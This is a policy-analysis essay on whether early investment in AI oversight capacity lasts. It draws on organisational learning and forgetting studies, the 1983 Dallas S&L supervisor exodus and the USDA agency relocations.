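# Does early investment in AI governance build lasting oversight capacity?

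## What does the claim say, and what would count as evidence?

AI governance is the set of laws, public bodies and company rules that people use to try to steer how artificial intelligence is developed and used. It depends on oversight capacity, which is the ability of a government or company to find out what an AI system can do, judge the risk and act on that judgement. A government's oversight capacity is one kind of state capacity, which *AI meets the cascade of rigidity* (Pahlka, 2024) defines as a government's ability to achieve its policy goals.

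Many people who work on AI policy argue that governments and AI companies should build oversight capacity early because it takes years to grow and each year's work makes the next year's more productive. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the best AI systems improve significantly from month to month, while major laws typically take years to draft, negotiate and implement. If oversight capacity also takes years to build, a government that waits until a danger is unmistakable will be unprepared for it.

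### The six parts of oversight capacity

Oversight capacity consists of people, methods, access to information, money, legal power and standing. The people must understand the technology well enough to question the companies that make it. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests and studies advanced AI, reports more than 100 technical staff, including senior alumni of two leading developers, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Most such institutes have no power to regulate.

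Methods are the ways these people find things out, most importantly evaluations, which are structured tests of what a model can do or how it behaves. Evaluators must also work out why a model passed or failed. The AI Security Institute has released a tool for this, Transect, which helps evaluators follow what an AI agent (a system that carries out tasks in many steps) did and check their interpretation against the full record.

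Staff and tests are of little use without access to the models. In spring 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos, a model with a strong ability to carry out cyberattacks. The UK institute was the only government body outside the United States to receive it for safety testing, according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), and released its findings six days after the announcement. The American agency that defends critical infrastructure still lacked the model weeks after its release, according to the Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank. Such access often depends on the developer's consent. In May 2026, for example, Google, Microsoft and xAI offered to show the US government their models early, according to Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment*.

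The clearest example for funding is the US centre, a small Commerce Department unit that began in 2023 as the US AI Safety Institute and is now called CAISI. IFP estimated that the centre would need up to $84 million a year to do everything assigned to it in the government's AI Action Plan, but it had about $15 million.

Legal power lets an overseer demand what a company would rather not give. For example, the European Union's AI Act requires companies to report certain serious incidents. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky* warns that this duty has important limits, and that a narrow reading would let serious incidents go unreported.

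An oversight body has standing if people with power listen to it. On 29 November 2026 the UK institute wrote to the Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, that AI "capabilities could advance faster than the ability to oversee and control them". The next day Burnham read the passage aloud to a committee of MPs (transcript in Byrne, 2026, *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham*). He also asked the institute to publish the letter, and the Prime Minister's Office promised that the institute would publish details of new international standards before the next G20 meeting (Prime Minister's Office, 2026, *We need to draw a line in the sand*). The institute had no legal power to compel any of these actions.

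### Four claims in one

"Early investment pays off" combines four claims, and each could be true while others are false. Capacity accumulates if spending on it produces more of it. It persists if it remains after staff, leaders or budgets change. It compounds if an organisation's existing capacity makes its next investment more productive, so that growth speeds up. It transfers if capacity built for one system or danger works on a different one.

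A hypothetical institute spends its first year hiring forty scientists and writing a set of questions to test whether a chatbot would help someone make a dangerous pathogen. The questions expose a weakness that the developer had missed, so the institute has accumulated capacity. In the third year a new minister freezes pay, most of the scientists leave for companies, and their successors don't know why the questions were written that way or how to score the answers. The institute hires again, and the second set of questions takes as long and costs as much as the first. Then developers begin to release agents that operate laboratory software by themselves, and the chatbot questions reveal little about them. The institute would have looked successful at the end of its first year, but it passed only the first test and failed the other three.

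The advantage of starting early depends on how much capacity survives from year to year. Suppose an organisation adds 10 units of capacity a year and keeps a share *s* of its existing stock *K*, so that next year's stock is *sK* + 10. If *s* is 0.9, the stock climbs towards 100 units and levels off there, because an organisation with 100 units loses as much each year as it gains. If *s* is 0.5, the ceiling is 20. When *s* is 0.9, an organisation that started ten years before a crisis has about 65 units by the time of the crisis, against 34 for one that started four years before. When *s* is 0.5, the early starter has about 20 units against 19, so six more years of investment add only about one unit.

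To model compounding, suppose each existing unit raises the yearly gain by *g*, so that next year's stock is (*s* + *g*)*K* + 10. Growth speeds up only if *s* + *g* is greater than 1, meaning that experience adds more each year than forgetting removes. An organisation that loses a tenth of its capacity annually needs a *g* above 0.1, while one that loses half needs a *g* above 0.5. The figures are invented and real capacity does not come in units, but in general, the less capacity an organisation retains, the more its experience must add for growth to speed up.

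Long lead times therefore don't justify starting as early as possible. If an institute takes four years to build, a government should start at least four years before it needs one. Starting as early as possible makes sense only if what the government builds in the first years is still worth having at the end. For that, the capacity has to persist and, because AI systems change so quickly, transfer to new systems.

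Each of the four claims calls for different observations:

| Claim | What would support it | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Capacity accumulates | After a period of investment, the organisation finds dangers it could not find before | Budget and headcount rise while findings stay the same |
| Capacity persists | New staff can run the old tests and explain the old decisions | The work stops when particular people leave |
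| Capacity compounds | An experienced organisation gets more from the same money and tools than a new one | Later work costs as much as the first |
| Capacity transfers | Staff and methods from one field give useful answers in another | The team starts again when the type of system changes |

An institute's tests may become cheaper simply because AI tools have become cheaper for everybody. A new organisation would then make the same saving, which is why the third row compares the institute with one.

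### Who makes the claim, and who doubts it

Quite different groups make versions of the claim. The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute*, the institute's founding document, argued that governments can regulate AI effectively only if they first understand it better. The legal scholars Winter and Bullock (2026) argue in *Radical Optionality* that governments should hold back from heavy regulation now while they build the means to regulate well later. IFP argues for funding the US centre, and the conservative America First Policy Institute's *Building AI Readiness in the U.S. Government* asks Congress for faster hiring of AI experts and for "hubs of strategic AI foresight".

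AI companies have their own version of this claim, about safety frameworks, which are written company policies on which model capabilities call for which safeguards and who decides. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind published their first frameworks in 2023 and 2024, before any law required them, and said they would revise them as they learned. On this view, an imperfect early framework is practice for a better one. Winter and Bullock point out that California and New York have since passed laws requiring similar documents.

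IFP goes further than most and says that one part of capacity will persist. Once the US centre has built its tests, IFP expects them to "run for many years before needing major updates", so the centre can hire many engineers at the start and move them to other work later. This may be true of some tests, but a test can still run on a model whose dangers the test does not measure, so a plan that relies on persistence also needs transfer.

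Most of the doubters are not arguing about whether early investment builds lasting oversight capacity. Adam Thierer defends "permissionless innovation", the principle that inventors should not need prior approval (R Street Institute, *Bottling Up Innovation, Adam Thierer's Fight for Technological Freedom*). Dean Ball, the main staff writer of the AI Action Plan, told 80,000 Hours that by trying to control AI early we might "lock ourselves in to some suboptimal dynamic". He also thinks democratic government is "sort of meant to be reactive". Bullock (2026) concedes that libertarians may expect agencies with new regulatory capacity to imagine problems to use it on, and that people who want strict rules today will find capacity-building too little.

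All of these objections are consistent with the view that capacity can be built and kept. Ball's worry about lock-in even depends on some persistence, since a government can lock itself in only to something that lasts. The plan Ball helped write also gives the US centre much of its work, so the disagreement is mainly about early rules and much less about early expertise. Rules and expertise may well last for different reasons. A law stays in force until someone repeals it, whereas expertise lasts only if people stay or teach their successors. Early investment could therefore leave rules in place after the people who understood them have gone, which would be a bad outcome.

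The factual premise, that the lead time is long, has had less scrutiny than the policy built on it. Winter and Bullock list it among their assumptions, which is reasonable in an essay about strategy, but the premise still needs to be tested.

### Why the evidence is hard to read

Agencies that still exist are easier to study than those that closed, because researchers can interview their staff and read their files. A closed agency's papers are scattered and its staff have moved on, so the record is skewed towards success. Suppose a government founds ten agencies, six close, and the remaining four all have deep expertise. Someone who studied only those four would conclude that agencies keep what they learn, but a minister about to found an eleventh should put its chance of lasting and building that expertise at four in ten.

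A second difficulty is that budgets and headcounts are easy to find but measure only inputs, and even these figures can vary between sources. *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House* (ABC News, 2026) gave the centre's allocation as $10 million a year, while IFP's figure is $15 million because it includes part of a loan. ABC News also reported that the centre had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research, which neither budget figure reflects.

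*Between Niti and Nyaya* (2026), a study of AI governance in North Carolina, shows the same gap between form and substance. The state's executive could create oversight teams and inventories of AI systems on its own authority, but it needed the legislature for enforcement. One interviewee explained that the state had paced some commitments to match its available staff, who would otherwise have been asked to do too much. The study also takes seriously the possibility that such structures are partly symbolic, and notes that organisations can adopt them in good faith. A count of oversight teams would not show whether they had enforcement powers or enough staff, or how far they were symbolic.

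Political support may explain both an institute's early funding and its later success. Ministers who value an institute give it money, but they also answer its letters and encourage companies to cooperate with it, so if it does well, the early money may or may not be the cause. Bullock writes that the early successes of the UK institute, which has ten times the funding of its American counterpart, demonstrate the importance of cultivating talent in government. They may, but the comparison alone can't establish this, because the UK institute also appears to have strong political support. The AI Security Institute reports £66 million a year, long-term funding commitments and a chief technology officer who is also the Prime Minister's AI adviser. In October 2026 HM Treasury announced a further £120 million in *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI* (2026).

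Finally, AI institutes and safety frameworks are only about three years old, so nobody can yet observe whether they last ten years. Much of the evidence must therefore come from older fields such as manufacturing, nuclear power and aviation. Technology in those fields mostly changes more slowly than AI does, so this evidence could make oversight capacity look more durable than it would be in AI. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives an example of how fast knowledge about AI can become outdated. Some rules identify risky models by the amount of computing power used in training, but developers can now also improve a model by letting it compute for longer when it answers, which may make those rules less effective.

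### Ranking the evidence

The most convincing evidence comes from natural experiments, in which an event outside the researchers' control changes one group but not a similar one. For example, if a government moves one agency to a distant city, causing many of its experts to resign, and leaves a comparable agency where it is, the difference in their later work is good evidence of how much the experts contributed. Studies that follow the same organisations over years are the next most convincing. They can show capacity growing or fading, though other things also change during that time. Comparisons of many organisations at a single moment are weaker because it is hard to separate the effects of investment from those of political support.

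Single cases are among the weakest kinds of evidence. A good history can show how an agency lost its expertise, and one clear failure is enough to refute the idea that capacity always lasts, but neither can show how often such losses happen. The judgements of interested parties are weaker still. Burnham, for example, called the UK institute "a global asset" and told MPs that Rishi Sunak deserved credit for founding it. His praise counts for slightly more than usual because Sunak led a rival party, but he was still a Prime Minister praising his own government's institute, and he had no way of knowing how Britain would have managed without it.

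How closely the evidence relates to AI also matters, but the best-designed studies tend to come from places like factories, where output is easy to count. The evidence from AI itself consists mostly of single cases and self-description. Even so, a precise estimate of how quickly a shipyard loses know-how may be less useful for understanding an AI institute than a rough account of another AI institute. Patterns that appear in both kinds of evidence deserve the most confidence.

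## Do organisations keep what they learn?

The best measurements of organisational learning come from factories, because labour and output are easy to count there. In 1936 T. P. Wright noticed that aircraft manufacturers needed less labour for each plane as they built more, a pattern called the learning curve. Its usual form is L = A × E^β, where L is the labour needed for the next unit, E is experience (counted in units built), A is the labour needed for the first unit, and β is a negative number that sets the speed of learning.

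Wright's estimates led engineers to adopt a standard curve on which each doubling of experience cuts labour per plane by 20% (a β of about −0.32). If the first plane takes 100,000 hours, the second takes 80,000, the fourth 64,000 and the eighth about 51,000. The gains then slow because the next doubling takes eight more planes and the one after that takes sixteen. However, learning rates differed widely, even for similar products and processes, in a review of more than 200 studies cited by Egelman, Epple and colleagues (2013) in *Learning by Doing in a Multi-Product Manufacturing Environment*.

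The classic learning curve assumes that organisations never lose what they learn. It counts every unit the organisation has ever made, so a plane built fifteen years ago adds as much experience as one built last month. Under this assumption, a company could close for a decade, reopen with new workers and be as efficient as it was when it closed.

### Adding forgetting to the learning curve

Economists relax this assumption by letting experience decay, as in the yearly model above, but month by month:

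K(t) = λK(t−1) + q(t−1)

Here K(t) is the stock of experience at the start of month t, q(t−1) is the experience gained in the previous month, and λ is the retention rate, the share of the stock that survives from one month to the next. If λ is 1, no experience is lost and the model reduces to the classic curve. Researchers estimate λ by finding the value that best explains how much labour each unit took. Suppose a shipyard builds quickly for a year and then slowly for a year. If its hours per ship rise during the slow year, and nothing else has changed, its older experience must have lost some of its value.

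*The Persistence and Transfer of Learning in Industrial Settings* (Argote, Beckman and Epple, 1990) applied this model to the American shipyards that built Liberty ships, the standard cargo ships of the Second World War, and found a λ of 0.75. At that rate, a yard would lose a quarter of its experience every month and keep only 3.2% of it after a year without production (0.75¹²). If oversight capacity faded this fast, there would be almost no point in building it more than a year before it was needed.

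The shipyard result has not held up well. Thompson (2007), in *How Much Did the Liberty Shipbuilders Forget?*, rebuilt the data from original records in the US National Archives, which let him account for changes in the mix of ships each yard built. He found much less forgetting than earlier researchers and concluded that the true rate "may well be zero". According to the blog essay *The Organisational Forgetting Curve*, the physicist César Hidalgo puts Thompson's estimates of forgetting at 3% to 6% a month. At those rates, a yard would keep between 48% and 69% of its experience through an idle year. Even 48% is about fifteen times the share in the original estimate.

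Benkard's *Learning and Forgetting* (2000) used Lockheed's labour hours for nearly all of the 250 L-1011 airliners it built between 1970 and 1984. The classic learning curve fitted the first 112 planes well, with labour per plane falling to about a sixth of what the first one had needed. Labour per plane then began to rise, although Lockheed had more cumulative experience than ever. Demand for airliners had been erratic, and Lockheed's output swung between 4 and 42 planes a year. When Benkard added forgetting to the model, its unexplained error (the sum of squared residuals) fell from 12.9 to 2.9. His preferred estimate of λ was 0.96, which means that 61% of the stock of experience remains after a year without production.

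Benkard also measured how much experience carried over to a new variant, the L-1011-500, which had a shorter fuselage and two fewer doors. A unit of experience on the older planes was worth only about 0.7 of a unit on the new one, so the first -500 needed about 25% more labour than another plane of the old type would have. Workers built both in the same plants, so he treats 0.7 as an upper limit on what would carry over to an entirely different aircraft.

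Kleiner, Nickelsburg and Pilarski (2012), in *Organizational and Individual Learning and Forgetting*, argue that Benkard mistook other problems for forgetting. Two of the three had worked as economists at McDonnell Douglas, a rival manufacturer, and knew that production lines also slow down when parts run short or when airlines take components from unfinished planes to repair grounded ones. Clement (2011), in *Is forgetting a problem?*, explains that the three built a model with these factors that closely tracked the costs of the McDonnell Douglas MD-80 without including forgetting. When they applied it to the L-1011, forgetting played a much smaller role than in Benkard's account.

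Their case has two weak points. They had no data on Lockheed's parts shortages, so they used a substitute measure. They also point out that costs at both companies rose only slightly around strikes and soon recovered, but Benkard's own figures imply a small effect too. With λ at 0.96, a three-month stoppage removes about 12% of the stock, which raises the labour needed per plane by about 8%. A small, brief rise in costs is therefore compatible with both accounts. The parts shortages are the more serious objection, and they make it likely that 0.96 overstates how fast Lockheed forgot.

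### Forgetting outside heavy industry

Results from service businesses conflict. In *The Acquisition, Transfer, and Depreciation of Knowledge in Service Organizations*, Darr, Argote and Epple (1995) followed 36 pizza stores in Pennsylvania, owned by 10 franchisees, for a year and a half. The stores' unit costs fell with experience, but the knowledge they gained faded rapidly. Knowledge passed between stores with the same owner but not between stores with different owners, although all 36 belonged to one chain.

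By contrast, *Learning and Knowledge Depreciation in Professional Services* (Boone, Ganeshan and Hicks, 2008) found "virtually no depreciation of knowledge" in seven years of project records from an architectural engineering firm. The firm even learned faster as it gained experience. This study is the closest match to oversight work because designing a building, like assessing an AI model, takes trained professionals weeks or months, and each project differs from the last. However, it covers only one firm.

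Egelman and colleagues found no forgetting either, in ten years of weekly data from a factory that makes high-technology components. They list six earlier studies that found significant forgetting and two that found little or none. They also explain that productivity can drop because workers wrongly apply habits from one product to another, and that a researcher who has not allowed for the change of product will mistake the drop for forgetting.

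No single retention rate fits all these cases, but estimates of forgetting fell both times when researchers re-examined the shipyards and the L-1011 with better records or a fuller model. For an organisation of professionals that keeps working, a λ of 0.96 is probably cautious, and 0.75 is hard to believe. Retention is less certain in an organisation that stops and restarts. *Do Projects Learn Across Space and Time?* (2026), a study of Olympic projects, notes that work done at long intervals suffers because people leave, retire or move to other teams in between.

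Forgetting is also hard to detect when the workload is steady. Benkard points out that a 20% learning rate with no forgetting may fit smooth production data just as well as a 25% rate with some forgetting. Similarly, an AI institute whose budget and workload have grown smoothly since it opened may retain everything it learns, or may lose a good deal each month and replace it. Outsiders won't be able to tell which until the growth stops.

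### What a head start is worth

Suppose a government starts an institute that puts in one unit of effort a month, and λ is 0.96. The stock is about 9.7 units after one year and 19.2 after three, and it levels off at 25.

Now suppose a second government starts from nothing at the end of the third year and works at the same rate. Both add a unit a month, so the new effort cancels out and only the original gap is left to decay. After two more years the first institute has 22.8 units and the second has 15.6. The head start has shrunk from 19.2 units to 7.2. The result depends heavily on λ:

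| Monthly retention rate (λ) | Share left after an idle year | Stock after three years | Ceiling | Head start left two years after the rival begins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 3.2% | 4.0 | 4 | almost none |
| 0.96 | 61% | 19.2 | 25 | 7.2 |
| 0.99 | 89% | 30.4 | 100 | 23.9 |
| 1.00 | 100% | 36.0 | none | 36.0 |

The advantage in performance is smaller than the advantage in stock because of the learning curve. At the speed of learning Benkard estimated, an organisation with 22.8 units would need about 21% less labour than one with 15.6 to do the same job. That is useful, but a rival could make up for it by hiring more people.

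Late starters may benefit from what earlier organisations learned. Argote and colleagues found that shipyards which opened later were more productive than earlier ones, seemingly because they took over lessons from the first yards. Once a yard was running, however, it no longer appeared to benefit from what the others were learning. An AI institute that publishes its methods would likewise give later institutes a better start, which is good for the world but reduces the first country's advantage.

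Forgetting also means that a government with a fixed budget retains more experience if it concentrates its effort close to the time of need than if it runs a slow, steady programme. Thirty-six units of effort spread evenly over three years leave 19.2 units at the end. If the government waits two years and puts in three units a month during the third, it finishes with 29. Benkard's simulations show a similar effect at Lockheed, where the average plane would have needed about 325,000 hours of labour instead of 374,000 if the company had built a single model at 40 planes a year instead of 20.

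This argument for waiting holds only if the government knows the date of the crisis two years ahead and can triple its effort at short notice. Few governments can hire AI specialists that fast. Uncertainty about timing and slow hiring are therefore part of the case for starting early, which would hold even if much of the early work faded.

### Where the knowledge is

The model treats λ as a single number, but an organisation keeps its knowledge in several places and loses it from some faster than from others. In *Toward an Understanding of Learning by Doing*, Levitt, List and Syverson (2012) tracked defects in nearly 200,000 cars at one plant over a year, starting just after the company had redesigned both the car and the production process. In eight weeks, defects fell from about 70 per car to about 20. The plant then added a second shift of new workers, who had spent one week watching the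 first shift. From the start, they made slightly fewer defects than the workers they had watched.

Levitt and colleagues conclude that most of what the plant learned in the first eight weeks was in its equipment and the way it organised the work. If that learning had been mainly in the heads of the first shift, the newcomers should have had to repeat much of it. Data on absences also support this conclusion, since defects rose only a little on days when more workers were missing. The researchers estimate that cutting absences to the level of the plant's better weeks would have reduced defects by about 1%.

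Staff turnover could still do harm. When the second shift arrived, the first shift, the managers and the engineers were all still at the plant, and an absent worker usually comes back. The plant never had to manage without the people who had designed the process. Regulators sometimes lose a whole group of experts within months, which is a much harder test of whether knowledge survives.

Organisations can also lose experience when people stay but change jobs. At Lockheed, union rules gave senior workers first claim on better jobs and let them displace junior colleagues during layoffs. A single vacancy could set off as many as ten job changes. Benkard believes this made forgetting worse, because workers who still remembered their old tasks were no longer doing them. A government that moves its officials to a new post every two years could lose experience in the same way.

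Tools and the organisation of work seem to lose the least knowledge, but they preserve only what someone has built into them. *The Organisational Forgetting Curve* retells Hidalgo's example of Moses Brown, an American who wanted to spin cotton by machine and had bought equipment from two men who had seen the British system. Nobody could make it work properly until Samuel Slater, who had operated such machines in Britain, arrived and repaired it. An automated test of an AI model likewise needs people who can tell when its scores are no longer meaningful.

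Routines rank next, provided that people practise them. Broekema (2025), in *Conceptualizing Organizational Forgetting in a Crisis Context*, explains that people recall routine behaviour more readily than written instructions, and that nobody has time to search documents during an emergency. Documents outlast employees and are easy to pass on, but they record complex lessons poorly, and staff may follow a protocol for years after everyone has forgotten the reason for it. People hold the most complex knowledge, often without realising it, and take it with them when they leave. Broekema's article is conceptual, so this part of the ranking rests on argument and examples rather than measurements like those from the car plant.

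Broekema also describes how lessons get lost as they pass between groups. The risk is lowest when the same unit learns, stores and applies a lesson, and highest when an outside body, such as a public inquiry, draws the lesson and the organisation has to absorb it. An AI institute that writes reports for other departments to act on is closer to the second case.

### When does capacity compound?

Compounding enters the monthly model as it did the yearly one, with the existing stock adding a share b of itself each month:

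K(t) = (λ + b)K(t−1) + q(t−1)

Growth speeds up, and an early starter's lead widens, only if b is above 1 − λ, which is 4% a month when λ is 0.96. If b is 2%, existing knowledge helps, but the stock still levels off, at 50 units instead of 25, and the early starter's lead disappears. If b is 6%, the stock reaches 52 units after three years, and the lead over a rival who begins then grows to about 84 units in the next two years.

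The main reason to think b might be large is absorptive capacity, a term Wesley Cohen and Daniel Levinthal introduced in 1990 for an organisation's ability to recognise valuable new knowledge from outside, take it in and use it. This ability depends on what the organisation already knows. A team that has spent two years testing models for dangerous biological knowledge can read a new paper on the subject and judge within an hour whether to change its tests. A new team might need weeks, or might not realise that the paper matters. Cohen and Levinthal concluded that a firm that fails to invest at the start in a fast-moving field may never catch up, because it can't judge what it is missing. This is very close to the argument for early oversight.

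AI research offers an unusually large supply of outside knowledge to absorb, which should raise b, but there is little direct evidence that b passes the threshold. The best example is the architectural engineering firm, which learned faster with experience and lost almost nothing, so even a small b would have been enough. Most factories instead make rapid early gains that then slow down. The economist Kenneth Arrow gave a reason for this in 1962, in a passage that Clement quotes: learning from repeating "essentially the same problem is subject to sharply diminishing returns". An organisation can keep learning quickly only if it keeps meeting new problems, as AI overseers certainly do, but new problems also make some old knowledge useless. If an institute retains 99% of its knowledge each month and 3% of what it retains becomes obsolete, its effective λ is back at 0.96.

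Experience can also make an organisation more skilled at an inferior method. Barbara Levitt and James March called this a competency trap in 1988. The method gives good results, so the organisation keeps using it and improves at it. A better method would give worse results at first, so the organisation never practises it enough to see the benefit. An AI institute used to testing chatbots could fall into this trap when it has to test agents, because its old tests run smoothly while its first tests of agents are slow and hard to interpret. In the model, the institute's stock would keep growing without improving its ability to find dangers. Broekema therefore allows that forgetting is sometimes useful, since it can free an organisation from outdated lessons and ineffective routines.

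### From factories to oversight

The competency trap is more dangerous in oversight than in manufacturing because overseers find out about their mistakes more slowly. When a worker at the car plant fitted a part badly, the plant's software often recorded the defect at once. An institute that wrongly declares a model safe may not find out for years, or ever if no accident happens. Organisations do learn from accidents, but accidents are harmful and happen irregularly.

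Even in manufacturing, output can be a misleading measure of what an organisation has learned. *How Much Did the Liberty Shipbuilders Learn?* (Thompson, 1997) examined the records of Calship, one of the largest wartime yards, where output per worker had risen impressively. Much of the rise coincided with more machinery and lower quality. As the yard got faster, its ships became more likely to develop serious fractures that endangered their crews. Measured by ships per worker, all of this would have counted as learning. An AI institute could likewise double the number of models it tests per employee by testing each one less thoroughly, and its annual report would show this as an improvement.

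The L-1011 and the car plant also show that even a modest change in the product can set production back. The car plant added two variants of the same basic model during the year, and both began with many more defects than the cars already in production. Over the last twelve weeks of the year, the third variant still had about 16 defects per car, against 8 for the other two, even though the variants shared a body frame and most of their mechanical parts. Successive generations of AI models may differ much more than that, and the overseers have no say in when the design changes.

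## What makes regulators keep or lose their expertise?

In September 1983 an American financial regulator lost most of its experts at once, which never happened at the car plant. The aftermath is the best causal evidence on how much a regulator's experts matter.

### The supervisors who would not move to Dallas

Savings and loan associations (S&Ls) took deposits from savers and lent mostly to home buyers. Twelve regional Federal Home Loan Banks supervised them, each in its own district. The bank for the ninth district (Arkansas, Louisiana, Mississippi, New Mexico and Texas) was based in Little Rock, Arkansas. Texas had wanted the office in Dallas since the 1950s, and it moved there in 1983, after Arkansas had lost influence in Congress.

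The move took only a few months, and the relocation packages were small. *The Effect of Bank Supervision on Risk Taking* (Kandrac and Schlusche, 2018) reports that 37 of the 48 people in the supervision division resigned, including its chief. Only two of the eleven who stayed worked in the field, and those two had to cover almost 500 savings and loans across 550,000 square miles. The bank's president had warned that supervisory skills were "not routinely available in any job market".

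This was a natural experiment because the office moved for better transport links, which had nothing to do with the health of local lenders. The rules did not change, and they were the same for federally chartered S&Ls in every district, so any difference that appeared after the move should reflect supervision. Kandrac and Schlusche measured the change in lending at about 170 of these S&Ls in the ninth district after the move and subtracted the change at similar lenders elsewhere. The two groups had followed parallel paths in the year before the move.

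The S&Ls that had lost their supervisors soon took more risk. Loans for commercial property and land development, together with investments in subsidiaries, had made up just under 10% of their assets at the end of 1982. After the move, this share rose by an average of 3 to 5 percentage points more than in other districts, and the gap exceeded 7 points by the end of 1985. These S&Ls also grew 15% to 21% faster. Their reported capital, the cushion that absorbs losses, rose slightly as a share of assets, so they looked safer in their own reports. Without accounting items such as goodwill, however, the ratio fell by about one percentage point.

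Kandrac and Schlusche estimate that the extra risk led to about 24 additional failures, which cost the deposit insurance fund $5.4 billion, or roughly $146 million for each person who resigned. The estimate is rough because they applied the link between risk and failure in other districts to the ninth, then multiplied the number of extra failures by the average cost of a failure there. S&Ls that failed in the ninth district were also about three times as likely as those elsewhere to have been short of capital a year before they failed, so the regulator was closing them late. Too few S&Ls had failed before 1983 for a before-and-after comparison, which makes this result less certain than the one on lending.

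The oil boom and bust in Texas and Louisiana does not seem to explain the increase in risky assets. Arkansas produced little oil, but its S&Ls increased their risky assets by about 5 points more than those in neighbouring Missouri, which belonged to another district. Commercial banks in the ninth district faced the same local economy but had different supervisors, and they showed no such increase. The peer-reviewed version of the study, *The Effect of Bank Supervision and Examination on Risk Taking* (2021), reports the same main effects.

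The experiment can't fully separate the loss of experience from the loss of staff, but the departures were concentrated among supervisors, who judged whether a loan was sound or a manager competent and pressed the lender's board to act. The district kept many of its examiners, who worked for Washington and checked the lenders' books, but lost nearly all the supervisors who could interpret what the examiners found. Examinations still fell by 28%, and many of those that remained lasted only part of a day. According to the 2017 draft by Kandrac and Schlusche, 43% of the district's examiners in 1984 were trainees, compared with 22% nationally.

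Dallas was an extreme case, since supervision almost stopped. *The Impact of Supervision on Bank Performance*, by Hirtle, Kovner and Plosser, examines smaller changes. It compares the largest banks in a district, which get more attention from supervisors, with similar banks that are not among the largest in their own districts. A 20% increase in supervisory hours was associated with earnings that were 9% to 10% less volatile, and the banks were no less profitable.

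### What the surge of 1986 implies

At the start of 1986, the other districts lent the ninth district 250 supervisors and examiners for six weeks. Examinations more than tripled from their 1985 level, and enforcement actions rose by 76%. Staff also sent more than 500 criminal referrals to the Department of Justice. Extra risk stopped building up when the borrowed staff arrived.

The visitors had none of what Kandrac and Schlusche call "soft information", the knowledge of a lender and its managers that never appears in the accounts. A local supervisor might know which chief executive plays down bad news. The visitors still achieved a great deal, though the study suggests they would have achieved more with such knowledge.

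The 250 visitors could stop the damage within weeks because other districts had spent years training them on the same kind of lender under the same rules. Their success suggests that a government could wait for trouble and then send in a team, but only if it already had trained people elsewhere. The surge moved expertise from one place to another without creating any. Bank Director's *When All The Examiners Left* (2020) points out that training replacements to the level of the departed examiners would take years, and that hiring experienced people from elsewhere leaves gaps there.

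A reserve of this kind also shrinks when trouble is widespread. San Francisco sent nobody in 1986 because California's S&Ls had problems of their own. And the surge came more than two years after the resignations, when lenders had already made the risky loans. It could stop them from making more but could not prevent losses on the existing loans.

The Dallas evidence therefore supports the narrower claim that expertise has to exist somewhere before a crisis and that the government must be able to move it quickly. The expertise need not already be in the body that will eventually use it. For AI, the experts would have to come from universities, other countries' institutes, or the companies being examined. Borrowing them from the companies would create a conflict of interest.

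It is unclear how long the ninth district would have needed to recover on its own. Supervision remained weak for at least two years, partly because a government-wide order to reduce staff at the end of 1983 discouraged recruitment. The rebuilding after a more recent relocation is better documented.

### Headcount recovered but experience did not

The Economic Research Service (ERS) is an agency of the US Department of Agriculture (USDA) that employs mostly economists. It studies food, farming and rural life and has no regulatory power, so in this respect it resembles most AI institutes more than the Dallas supervisors did. In September 2019 USDA moved most of its positions from Washington to Kansas City, along with those of the National Institute of Food and Agriculture (NIFA), which funds research. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, counted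 the permanent full-time staff at the end of each fiscal year. The ERS figures come from GAO's *Agency Relocations* (2022):

| End of fiscal year | ERS staff | Economists | Staff with more than two years at ERS |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 273 | 165 | 229 |
| 2019 | 210 | 131 | 177 |
| 2020 | 193 | 129 | 88 |
| 2021 | 246 | 168 | 83 |

Staffing fell further between these dates. *What gets lost in the move*, Casebolt's 2026 brief from the Partnership for Public Service, puts the low point at 144 staff in January 2020. ERS published about half its usual number of research reports during the disruption. Output was close to its earlier level by fiscal 2021, and by June 2022 the agency had 285 staff, more than before the move.

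Staff at both agencies were still less experienced in 2021 than in 2018. Two thirds of ERS staff had been there for two years or less, compared with 16% in 2018. Average service at both agencies fell from around 17 years in 2018 to between 8 and 10 in 2021, according to Casebolt.

Newcomers soon produced as many reports as the veterans had, which may mean that experience matters less than people think. But the count doesn't measure whether the reports were as good. An in-depth ERS report can take two years, so some of the 2021 reports may have begun under people who had since left. Nestle (2026), in *American tragedy redux*, doubts that the agency ever recovered. As a nutrition scholar, Marion Nestle knows its work well, but she also opposed the move from the start.

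NIFA's record is easier to interpret because processing grants is a more uniform task than writing reports. The agency lost seven of its eight budget staff in fiscal 2019. By the end of March 2020 it had made no payments on that year's capacity grants, which go to universities under formulas set in law. In each of the previous three years, at least a third of these grants had received a payment by that point. Nearly all had been paid by the end of May, and the next year every grant was on time. Competitive grants took 30 days longer to process for one year, then moved faster than in any of the previous five years. By then 79% of the staff were recent hires. This fits the evidence from the car plant, where procedures preserved knowledge better than individuals did. Routine work recovered within about a year, but it is still unclear whether the agencies' judgement did.

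Because a statute requires ERS to publish short-term outlook reports on farm markets, managers gave them priority and their number held steady throughout, but research suffered. An AI institute with a statutory duty to test certain models could likewise complete the required tests but give up the exploratory work that finds new dangers.

Other agencies may not recover in two years. GAO had no comparison group, and the pandemic made remote work normal just as the two agencies were hiring, which officials thought helped recruitment. And nearly a third of ERS staff were still in Washington in 2021.

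USDA seems to have learned little from its earlier move of research staff to Kansas City. Its 2019 economic analysis assumed that nobody would leave, but about 85% of the affected employees did (Farm Policy News, *76% of USDA Researchers Tell Union They Won't Relocate*). GAO criticised the analysis for omitting attrition, and in 2022 USDA generally agreed with GAO's recommendations on how to plan such moves. Yet in April 2026 the department ordered more research staff to Kansas City (Heller, 2026, *USDA announces relocations for research staff*). Four months later, it had still not studied how many would leave (Heckman and Newhouse, 2026, *USDA hasn't looked at staff attrition ahead of relocations*).

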